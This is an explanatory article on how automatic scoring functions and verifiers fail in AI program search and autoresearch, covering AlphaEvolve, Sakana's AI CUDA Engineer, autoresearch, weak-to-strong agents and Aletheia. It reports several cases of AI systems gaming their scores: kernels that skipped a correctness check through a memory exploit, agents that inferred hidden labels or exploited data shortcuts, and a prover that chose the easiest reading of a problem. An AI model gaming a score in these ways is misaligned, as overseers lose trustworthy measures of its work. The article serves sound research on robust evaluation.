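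Making a generated verifier less strict can also make it check too little. One Terminal-Bench task asks which positions in six proteins have a certain unnamed feature. Qwen Code, another agent program, wrote a verifier that worked out its own answer and required an exact match. Its answer was wrong, so it rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifier checked only the format and whether each position held the amino acid cysteine, and it agreed with the official verdict on all seven candidates. But the six wrong candidates had missing or damaged answer files. A well-formed list of the wrong cysteines, a likely mistake for a real agent, would have passed. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their verifiers in a self-improvement loop, where a generator could learn to exploit such gaps.

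## Program search guided by an automatic score

Evolutionary program search gives a generator thousands of chances to exploit gaps in a verifier. A language model edits programs, an automatic scoring function runs and rates each one, and the higher-scoring programs become starting points for further edits. The user normally writes the scoring function once, before the search begins.

### How AlphaEvolve works

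The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A run has five steps:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and a scoring function.
2. The system takes some of the better programs from a store of past attempts and puts them in a prompt.
3. Two Gemini models propose edits. The faster one provides a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one provides fewer but better ones.
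4. The system runs each edited program, and the scoring function rates the result.
5. Programs that work and score well go into the store, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve stores many programs, whereas the simplest loop that builds on its own results keeps only the current best version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two ways to organise the store. An island model keeps several populations that evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites groups programs by traits such as length and complexity, and keeps the best in each group. Either way, a program can survive without having the top score, and a later edit may turn it into something better.

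FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, used millions of model samples, and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can run one evaluation in parallel for hours.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. Some of these records were soon beaten. In one problem about functions, AlphaEvolve raised the best lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.901564 with a gradient-based method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run that also discovered gradient methods reached 0.961. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched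 or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

For most of the 67 problems, the evolving programs were themselves search procedures. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, so one slow call to a language model could lead to millions of fast attempts. A program's score was the score of the best construction it found.

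This makes good use of the model, but it also requires a much more robust scoring function. If one construction in a million exploits a fault in the score, a million random attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A search that seeks higher scores may find one much sooner.

### Cheap tests before costly ones

AlphaEvolve's users can arrange their tests in stages, so that a program reaches a slower test only if it does well on the faster ones. Suppose a quick test takes one second, a full test takes 100 seconds, and one program in ten passes the quick test. Checking 1,000 programs then takes 11,000 seconds instead of 100,000.

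Early stages can remove a large share of candidates. In *ParEVO*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had a model write 29,700 parallel-programming examples for training other models. Compiling each one and running its unit tests removed 15,880 of them before anyone needed to measure speed.

Testing programs in stages doesn't increase false acceptances, since a wrong program has to pass every stage. But later stages can't correct an early false rejection, so if a quick early test passes only 80% of good programs, the search loses the other 20%.

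The order of the tests also affects the search. A strict test run only at the end protects the user from an invalid result, but the search may have spent the whole run exploiting the weaker test that guided it. Running the strict test periodically on the leading programs would expose this earlier.

### How searches exploited loose scores

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this kind of fault on the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, for every shift between 0 and 1. The score depended on numerically estimated integrals. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that scored impossibly high because of errors in the estimates. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

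The researchers would now allow only functions made of flat steps of equal width, as they did in related problems. This closes the gap because the overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width. The computer can therefore find the lowest overlap exactly by checking only a limited number of shifts.

Sampling causes similar trouble when a condition must hold everywhere. In another task, AlphaEvolve looked for polynomials whose size stays as large as possible all the way around a circle. The scoring function took the lowest value at a set of sample points. The true minimum may lie between two points, so the error can only make a polynomial look better than it is. The search used a limited number of points to save time, and a later check of the results used more.

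Rounding is another source of error. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the paper compares a fast scoring function that used ordinary rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about how densely spheres can fill space, a usable verifier required both exact fractions and extra digits.

A small error is acceptable if a proof shows that it doesn't matter. The kissing-number problem is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its score added up the depths of all the overlaps, and rounding can keep this total from reaching exactly zero. But a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to prove that a valid arrangement existed close by. In a different problem about points on a sphere,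 the check accepted an error below 10⁻⁸, and the proof was left for later work. Passing that check identified a promising candidate but did not establish that an exact solution existed.

A surprising score can also reveal a mistake in what the user expected. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of a score the researchers thought it could reach. When they examined its polynomials, they found they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician later proved it.

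Writing a scoring function can take much longer than expected. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to prepare a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions.

A language model can help develop the scoring function. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) evolved a scoring function for robot-control programs, choosing the best version by a majority vote of language-model judgements, and then kept it unchanged while evolving the programs themselves. Programs evolved with scoring functions that had not gone through this process solved neither of the two test domains. Keeping the function unchanged makes scores comparable throughout the search, but any remaining gap between the score and the intended goal also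 persists throughout.

### An impossible packing

Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find the smallest box that holds n copies of a shape, where the box is a larger version of the same shape. The search tried to minimise

score = s + total area of overlap,

where s is the size of the box relative to one copy.

Take four squares with sides of length 1. They fit exactly into a box of side 2, and since their total area is 4, no smaller square can hold them. Now shorten the sides of the box by δ and keep one square in each corner. The four pairs of neighbours each overlap by an area of δ, and the two diagonal pairs each overlap by δ². The score becomes

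(2 − δ) + 4δ + 2δ² = 2 + 3δ + 2δ².

The penalty for overlapping is larger than the saving from a smaller box, so the search has no reason to make the squares overlap.

Rounding errors can make squares that only touch appear to overlap slightly. Suppose a programmer therefore ignores any overlap smaller than 0.001. With δ = 0.0009, the scoring function detects no overlap and returns 1.9991. This is better than any valid packing can achieve, so the search will rank it above them.

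A smaller tolerance reduces the false gain but doesn't remove it. The remainder matters because real improvements can also be tiny. One of AlphaEvolve's new bounds, on a different problem, differed from the old one only in the eighth decimal place.

Repairing the packing before scoring it is safer. Moving the squares apart until they no longer overlap brings the box back to side 2. Moving them slightly further than necessary makes rounding errors count against the candidate, so the score is a conservative bound.

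The formula can fail even with perfect arithmetic. Two circles of radius 1 fit into a larger circle of radius 2. Moving their centres closer by δ reduces the radius of the larger circle by δ/2, but the overlap is a thin lens with an area of only about (4/3)δ^1.5. With δ = 0.0625, the score is

1.9688 + 0.0207 = 1.9895,

so the invalid packing beats the valid one. Multiplying the penalty by a larger number makes the best overlap smaller but never zero. Penalising the depth of the overlap, as in the kissing-number problem, does remove the incentive. Georgiev and colleagues say they chose their penalty so that the best packings could not contain overlaps, so they may have adjusted it for cases like this.

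### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company reported that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Outside users soon tested the kernels. One, who posts as main_horse, found that a kernel with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the standard version.

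In its correction, Sakana AI credited main_horse and said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The evaluation apparently computed the right answer with the standard version first, so a kernel that did little work could return memory that still held that answer. The company said it had also found other exploits and strengthened the evaluation, and that it would revise its paper.

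Running the new kernel before the standard version, or clearing the memory between them, would block this particular exploit. A check for implausible speeds would also help, because no kernel can run faster than the chip's hardware allows, just as no function in the overlap problem can score above 0.411.

Later in 2025, Sakana AI researchers released robust-kbench, a kernel benchmark that tests correctness under more varied conditions.

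### Where the gains come from

A higher score can be genuine without coming from a new algorithm. The search may have adjusted a few numbers, recalled a known idea, or fitted its program to the particular tests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a data set for examining these possibilities. It contains 121 runs of four systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The runs cover six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with 100 rounds of search per run.

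The paper does not divide the total gain between these sources, which would be difficult because one edit often does several things at once, and 67% of the edits had more than one label. The paper's experiments do provide separate evidence about each source.

A language model sorted about 10,500 edits into nine types. Edits that replaced a central part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, but made up only about a tenth of the total. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds. That figure is less reliable because there were only 104 such edits, and this was the only type on which the model agreed poorly with a human reviewer. These odds don't measure the size of the improvements.

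Adjusting numbers, or retuning, was the most common type of edit. An experiment tested how much retuning could achieve alone by changing only the numerical settings of 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. It used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses which settings to try next based on earlier results. With 24 trials per program, retuning improved 22 of the 36. It matched or beat the whole run's final best score for 13 of the 15 programs where the two were compared. In one run, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 rounds, while retuning a program from the same run reached 0.886.

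This suggests that ordinary tuning could replace much of the later search on mathematical tasks. It may not replace the whole search, since the tuning started from programs that evolution had already produced.

EvoTrace doesn't directly measure recalled ideas, but the AlphaEvolve experiments provide some evidence about them. On several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve found the known best function almost at once, and Georgiev and colleagues think the model recognised the problem from the scoring function. On another solved problem, which the model did not seem to recognise, the search reached 1.5080, while the known answer is about 1.5675. Matching a known result may therefore be weak evidence of how well the system would do on an unsolved problem.

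**Overfitting.** The contest problems' public tests guided the search, but their private tests did not. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the first and last programs in 30 cases. By their summary count, the private score improved in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

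About 30% of the lines added during the runs were also ones that an earlier edit had deleted. In one run, the search kept removing and restoring the same setting for a cooling rate. The paper's main text describes these repeated lines as identical, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, so the share of exact repeats may be lower.

### Choosing changes without task scores

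If a search can overfit its score, one option is to stop using the score for selection. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried this with coding agents that modify their own software while the underlying language model stays the same. Their method, ELITE, works as follows:

1. The agent examines its own code and proposes seven improvements.
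2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same version of itself.
3. Automatic checks remove versions that don't run or that break required parts of the agent.
4. A language model reads the remaining versions and decides which changes would work well together.
5. It writes those changes into one new version.
6. If the new version passes stricter checks of basic operation, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.

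The agent never attempts a benchmark task during this process. Ren and colleagues compared this method with two that use task results, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM selected changes using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. None of the methods used the other two benchmarks for selection.

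| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

DGM and HGM did slightly better on the tasks they had used for selection, but hardly improved on the others. ELITE improved on all three benchmarks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the underlying model, ELITE was again behind on SWE-bench Pro and ahead on the other two, though its lead on SWE-bench Verified was under three points.

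These methods differ in many ways, so a version of ELITE that changed only the selection step gives a cleaner comparison. Like the original, it made seven separate versions in each round, but it tested them on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the one with the highest score. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Selecting by score helped on the benchmark used for selection and seemed to hurt on the other two, but this evidence comes from a single run. The scores on those two seem to come from about 50 tasks each, so the gaps of three and seven points are only about two and four tasks.

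ELITE still depends on a verifier, although a much simpler one than a benchmark. Without the automatic checks, its results fell to 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%, below those of the starting agent on every benchmark.

The method also had good proposals to work with. After one run finished, Ren and colleagues tested the seven versions from the first successful round. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The combined version scored 81.7% and accounted for most of the improvement in the whole run. Almost any choice would have worked well in that round, so it is weak evidence of how well the model can tell good changes from bad ones.

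Later rounds were less consistent, and two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse. Choosing changes without task scores would be riskier when good proposals are rare, as in Hu and Tang's experiments.

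## Machine-learning experiments kept or discarded by one number

The best-known autoresearch loop, which keeps a change to machine-learning code only if one number improves, dates from March 2026, when Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gave an agent the training code of a small language model and let it experiment overnight. The project has three main files:

- `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure. The agent may change anything in it.
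- `prepare.py` supplies the data and the evaluation. The agent is supposed to leave it alone.
- `program.md` gives the agent its instructions, which a person writes in ordinary language.

In each experiment, the agent edits `train.py`, trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, and reads the *validation loss*, the model's error on text kept out of training. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and otherwise restores the previous version. The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so models that split text into different units can be compared.

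Every model trains for five minutes, so about 12 experiments fit into an hour, and the agent can change a model's size or design and still compare scores. But results from different chips aren't comparable, as Karpathy points out. A five-minute test may also favour changes that help early in training and stop helping later.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found about 20 improvements. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then tried its changes on a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record list of a related Karpathy project, tracks how long eight chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 tests. On the 24-layer model, the changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

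Repeat runs make this result more convincing. Before the changes, Karpathy trained the larger model seven times with identical settings. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the seven models scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677, three of them below GPT-2. Their average, 0.2571, is too close to GPT-2's score to show that the old recipe beat it. With the agent's changes, five runs averaged 0.2690, even though the model trained on about 8% less text relative to its size. Both the model's size and the tests differed from those that had guided the agent, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement from the 20 changes as a group, though some of them may have had no effect.

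### Rules that exist only in the prompt

*karpathy/autoresearch*, a walkthrough of the project, notes that nothing in the code stops the agent from cheating. The ban on editing `prepare.py` is only an instruction. The agent could also bypass the five-minute limit, because the code that stops training is in `train.py`, the file the agent edits. `train.py` also prints the final score, so the agent could make it print any number. Karpathy's guide tells users to "disable all permissions", presumably so that the agent can work overnight without asking for approval.

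The walkthrough concludes that the prompt was enough protection for this project with Claude. That may be true for a well-behaved model making a few hundred attempts, but relying on the prompt alone would be risky in a longer search, given how Sakana AI's kernels got past their correctness check.

The loop also depends on nothing else changing the code. In an account published by O'Reilly, a developer ran a similar loop overnight. Of 40 experiments, the agent kept 9 and discarded 28, and 3 crashed. Validation loss fell by 5.9% before progress stopped. The developer found in the logs that a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, had been changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the file and before training began. The agent looked only at the saved versions, so it missed the change. Its scores were accurate for the altered programs, not for the ones it had written.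 The developer lost about four hours of computing and plans to check the file before every run in future.

### How luck selects useless changes

Selection by one number is subject to error even when the agent is honest and the machine is stable, because training the same code with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) gives slightly different losses. A change with no effect will therefore appear to help or hurt a little.

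Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes, and the noise in each measured gain follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one such gain is below x times s. All 100 stay below that level with probability Φ(x)^100, which is one half at x = 2.46. The average of the largest gain is slightly higher:

average largest gain = s × ∫ x · 100 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^99 dx ≈ 2.5s,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The figure is about 1.5s for 10 useless changes and 3.2s for 1,000, so the error grows slowly with the number of attempts but starts large.

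Autoresearch tries its changes one after another and keeps any that sets a new record. If every version is equally good, the nth one measured is the best so far with probability 1/n. Counting the starting version as the first, the expected number of useless changes kept out of 100 is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

An agent that tried 700 useless changes would keep about 6 by luck. Karpathy's agent found about 20 apparent improvements, so luck alone is unlikely to account for them all, but it could account for a few.

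A lucky best score also causes real improvements to be rejected later. After 100 useless changes, the stored best score is about 2.5s too good, so a real improvement worth s would beat it only about 7% of the time. Measuring the current best again before each comparison would raise that rate to 76%, but it would also let through half of all useless changes.

### Repeat runs, margins and fresh data

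Three corrections deal with different parts of the problem:

| Correction | Error it reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs with new seeds | Luck in training: averaging k runs divides s by √k | Any accidental fit to the validation data, which all the runs share |
| Minimum margin | Acceptance of useless changes that look slightly better | Real gains smaller than the margin are lost, and the measured gains of accepted changes are still too high on average |
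| Fresh data | Accidental fit to the validation data | Luck in training, unless someone also trains the model again |

Testing on fresh data can't replace repeat runs, because a lucky seed can produce a model that really is better. That model will also do well on new data, even if the change the agent credits had no effect.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, shows how to combine repeat runs with a margin. The company asked 18 AI models to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times on seeds it could not change. A separate program accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss was exactly 3.28 would meet that threshold by luck about one time in a thousand.

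These figures imply that the standard deviation of a single run is about 0.0013. If 100 useless changes were each measured once, the best would appear to gain about 0.003, more than twice the margin. The extra certainty required more training steps. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass this check, compared with 3,250 under the public leaderboard's rules. Repeated claims also make a false acceptance more likely. If an agent submitted 100 different recipes that were all exactly at 3.28, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 10%.

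All the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference in their results to how they handled noise. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after testing a single seed, or treated their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when a result looked promising. In 42 runs, the agent found that results varied much less when it repeated a recipe on the same seed than when it changed the seed, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed could reveal smaller differences without extra compute.

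The stronger models also reexamined changes they had already accepted. Kimi K3, for example, deleted two mechanisms from its earlier record after a later change made them useless. In another set of speedruns, Prime Intellect tested removing components one at a time and let the model retune some settings. This cut about 20 steps, because some components had been making training worse.

### Reproducing a model from 32 tokens

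None of these runs used fresh data inside the loop, and an agent that consults the same validation set hundreds of times could slowly fit its choices to that set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) tested whether this happens. The agents in the study followed a loop like autoresearch's on eight data sets, covering tables, images, text and human preferences. The validation data stayed outside the agents' workspace, and they could reach it only through a scoring program.

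The test used three separate instances of Claude Opus:

1. An *explorer* searched for a good model, using validation scores as feedback.
2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a *compressor* described its strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words).
3. A *reproducer* received only this description and the training data, and trained its own model.

If the reproducer did as well as the explorer, the useful part of the strategy must have fitted into the description. A short description leaves little room for accidental details of the validation set, and a standard inequality makes this precise. Take a model that nobody selected using the validation set. The chance that its accuracy on n validation examples is more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the description can take only M forms, the reproducer can produce at most M models.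 The chance that any of them is that far off is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to δ gives

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ).

With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, δ = 5% and 50,000 validation examples, ε is about six percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose to be very useful, because it allows for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. They therefore use the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity and rely mainly on the experiment.

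For 38 of 41 new bests, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. One language-modelling strategy still worked when its description was compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the description lost details such as the batch size.

The 5% allowance makes this less impressive than it sounds. Bertran and colleagues also tried reproducers with no description, which did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. On two data sets, census incomes and film reviews, these reproducers were only about 3% behind the best accuracy in a related experiment, so they would probably have passed the test too. But on a synthetic gene-expression data set, they averaged 62% accuracy while the best model reached 75%, so the descriptions carried useful information there.

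In the related experiment, the explorer learned only whether each submission beat the current best, not its score. On all eight data sets, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

One-bit feedback also gives a more useful guarantee, because it limits how many sequences of answers the explorer can receive. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences could lead to the final model. For 5,000 validation examples, the formula bounds the gap between the model's measured and true accuracy at 4.7 points, with 95% confidence across all seven improvements. A tighter calculation reduced this bound to 2.5 points or less on the five classification tasks. The observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

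### Overfitting on purpose

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They let explorers see the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. In response, explorers trained on the validation data. Of 102 new best results, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than their score on held-out data.

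Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 points. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so 86% of the failures indicated real overfitting. As with any verifier, this share depends on how common the fault is. If only 5% of results were overfitted, about 36% of the failures would indicate real overfitting at the same error rates.

The test was also easy, because the reproducers had no validation data and were told to ignore any advice to use it, so they could hardly have copied this kind of cheating. A strategy that gained half a percent through hundreds of lucky choices would be much harder to detect, and a 5% allowance would hide it. The results are good evidence that ordinary searches of this length don't overfit badly, but they can't show whether a particular small gain is real.

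### Agents that research weak-to-strong supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open research problem and far more freedom to use the score. The problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

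The score, *performance gap recovered* or PGR, compares the strong model trained this way (the student) with two reference points:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model would reach 80% after training on true labels, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher.

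The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in an isolated environment, and shared their findings on a forum. The researchers kept the true labels outside these environments. Agents could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

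The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

The two efforts are not directly comparable, because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The 0.97 is also the best of many results on the test set that the scoring service used, so it probably includes some luck. Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions turned the test set into a validation set. Luck could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between 0.23 and 0.97, but an agent can also raise the score in other ways.

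Several of the agents' methods were sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.93, made small random changes to the strong model and favoured those that led it to confidently prefer the same reply regardless of the order in which the two replies appeared. This method requires no labels. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, used both models' confidence and whether they agreed to estimate which of the weak model's labels were likely to be wrong, then corrected those labels before training.

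Giving each agent a different research direction at the start led to faster progress and a higher final score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents exploited luck by training models with many random seeds, keeping the one with the highest score, and using it to train the next generation. Others worked out some of the hidden labels from how the score changed between submissions to the scoring service.

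Agents also found shortcuts in the data. In a second task, judging solutions to mathematics problems, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could score well without learning from the weak model. In a third task, judging computer programs, agents grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also wrote tests and ran the programs. Testing is a good way to judge code, but it doesn't use the weak model's labels or the strong model's abilities, so it doesn't measure weak-to-strong supervision.

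The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only at an extremely low limit of about ten across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, agents chose their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

One possible reason is that cutting the number of useless candidates from 100 to 10 reduces the expected false gain only from 2.5s to 1.5s. Returning one bit per submission, with a fixed limit on improvements, would more tightly restrict what agents could learn about the hidden labels, but Wen and colleagues don't report trying it. It also wouldn't prevent the shortcuts, which agents can use with little information from the scoring service.

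Each task also had a second test set from a different source or difficulty level, but on mathematics and programming, methods that relied on shortcuts did well there too. New examples remove accidental patterns, but the most common answer to a mathematics problem tends to be right in any similar collection. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the search and kept the other two to check whether the resulting ideas worked elsewhere.

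### From chat preferences to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat task to mathematics and programming. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods. The idea with the highest score worked on both new tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it depended on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

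Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system and a data set of preferences about helpfulness. The best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. The method requires the strong model to have clear preferences before training, and on this data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they did not draw out the model's knowledge, since they had it choose between the two replies in a single token, without reasoning first.

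The researchers argue from these results that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve without overfitting. Their experience supports much of this. Agents progressed quickly once a score existed, but two of the three tasks proved unsuitable for guiding the search, even though the researchers had worked hard to remove shortcuts beforehand.

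Prime Intellect's results suggest that carrying out experiments is still a bottleneck for most models. Given the same task and acceptance test, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, while several other models closed less than 10%. No model found a fundamentally new method.

Small models made it possible to test a new idea in under two hours, but their scores did not predict the result of the production trial with Sonnet 4. Testing on models of Sonnet 4's size would have been more informative, but far too slow and costly to do hundreds of times.

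## A model judging proofs: 700 open Erdős problems

Someone has to read a proof written in ordinary language and decide whether each step follows, because there is no test to run or loss to measure. For a research problem, only a few people may be able to do this. Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a language model as the verifier. In December 2025 the company ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open, and people then graded the answers that the verifier had passed.

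### Why the verifier is a separate step

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, which has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini models. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser repairs it. They repeat this until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a fixed limit. If they reach the limit, Aletheia reports failure.

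The design came from the researchers' observation that a model recognised flaws it had missed while writing when they separated its finished answer from the reasoning that had produced it and added suitable instructions. They offer two possible explanations but don't claim to know which is right. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

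Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 olympiad-style problems. Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, scored lower with the same base model at every amount of computing tried. That comparison tests the whole loop, not the verifier alone. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, while using about twice the computing. Selecting problems that Aletheia had solved favours Aletheia. Four of the five that Deep Think missed had published solutions, so better literature search could explain much of the gap.

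The option to give up makes the remaining answers more reliable. Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 olympiad problems and scored 98.3% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and over 82% of its answers were correct.

Aletheia can also search the web. After being trained to use search, it rarely invented papers, but it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. These errors are harder for a verifier to catch, because checking that the paper exists is not enough.

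### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. "Open" there means roughly that nobody has found a published solution. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on all 700 open problems between 2 and 9 December 2025.

| Stage | Number left | What happened to the others |
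|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 | 488 produced no approved answer |
| Answers people could grade | 200 | 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 were fundamentally flawed |
| Correct for the question intended | 13 | 50 answered a different question |

The verifier's precision was therefore

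63 / 200 = 31.5% for technical correctness, and

13 / 200 = 6.5% for answering the question intended.

A mathematician checking these answers would read about three for each technically correct one and about 15 for each useful one. The share that is technically correct is slightly uncertain, since it would be about 30% if the 12 ambiguous answers were all wrong and about 35% if they were all right. Most of the initial graders also weren't specialists in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 for the experts.

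Precision was much lower than on the olympiad problems or the exercises. Open problems are harder, so fewer candidates are correct, which lowers precision. The Erdős run also used a weaker base model than the one used for the other scores.

### What the 488 could hide

The 31.5% gives no indication of how many correct proofs the verifier rejected, because nobody graded the other 488 problems. Leaving out the 12 ambiguous answers, these two cases would both produce exactly the observed result:

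| Correct proofs among the 488 | Problems with a correct proof | Correct proofs passed (t) | Wrong answers passed (f) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 100% | 22% | 31.5% |
| 63 | 18% | 50% | 24% | 31.5% |

In the first case the verifier rejects none of the correct proofs, and in the second it rejects half of them. The table also simplifies by assuming one finished candidate per problem. Aletheia may have had no complete proof for some of the 488, and the verifier may have rejected several drafts for others. Measuring the verifier would require people to grade a sample of the drafts it rejected.

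### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 missed the intended question, often by solving a trivial version of it. Some problem statements were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one. The researchers hadn't given it the website's list of conventions, so some of these errors were avoidable.

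Feng and colleagues noticed that the model tended to choose whichever reading of a problem was easiest to answer, and they compare this to reward hacking. The loop probably makes the tendency worse because it stops once the verifier approves a proof, which happens soon for an easy reading and seldom for a hard one.

Erdős-75 shows that even a careful reader can be misled. The problem is about colouring graphs, which are networks of points and links, so that linked points never share a colour. The question is whether some graph needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, even though its finite parts contain large sets of unlinked points. Specifically, for every ε > 0, any sufficiently large finite set of n points in the graph must include more than n^(1−ε) with no links between them.

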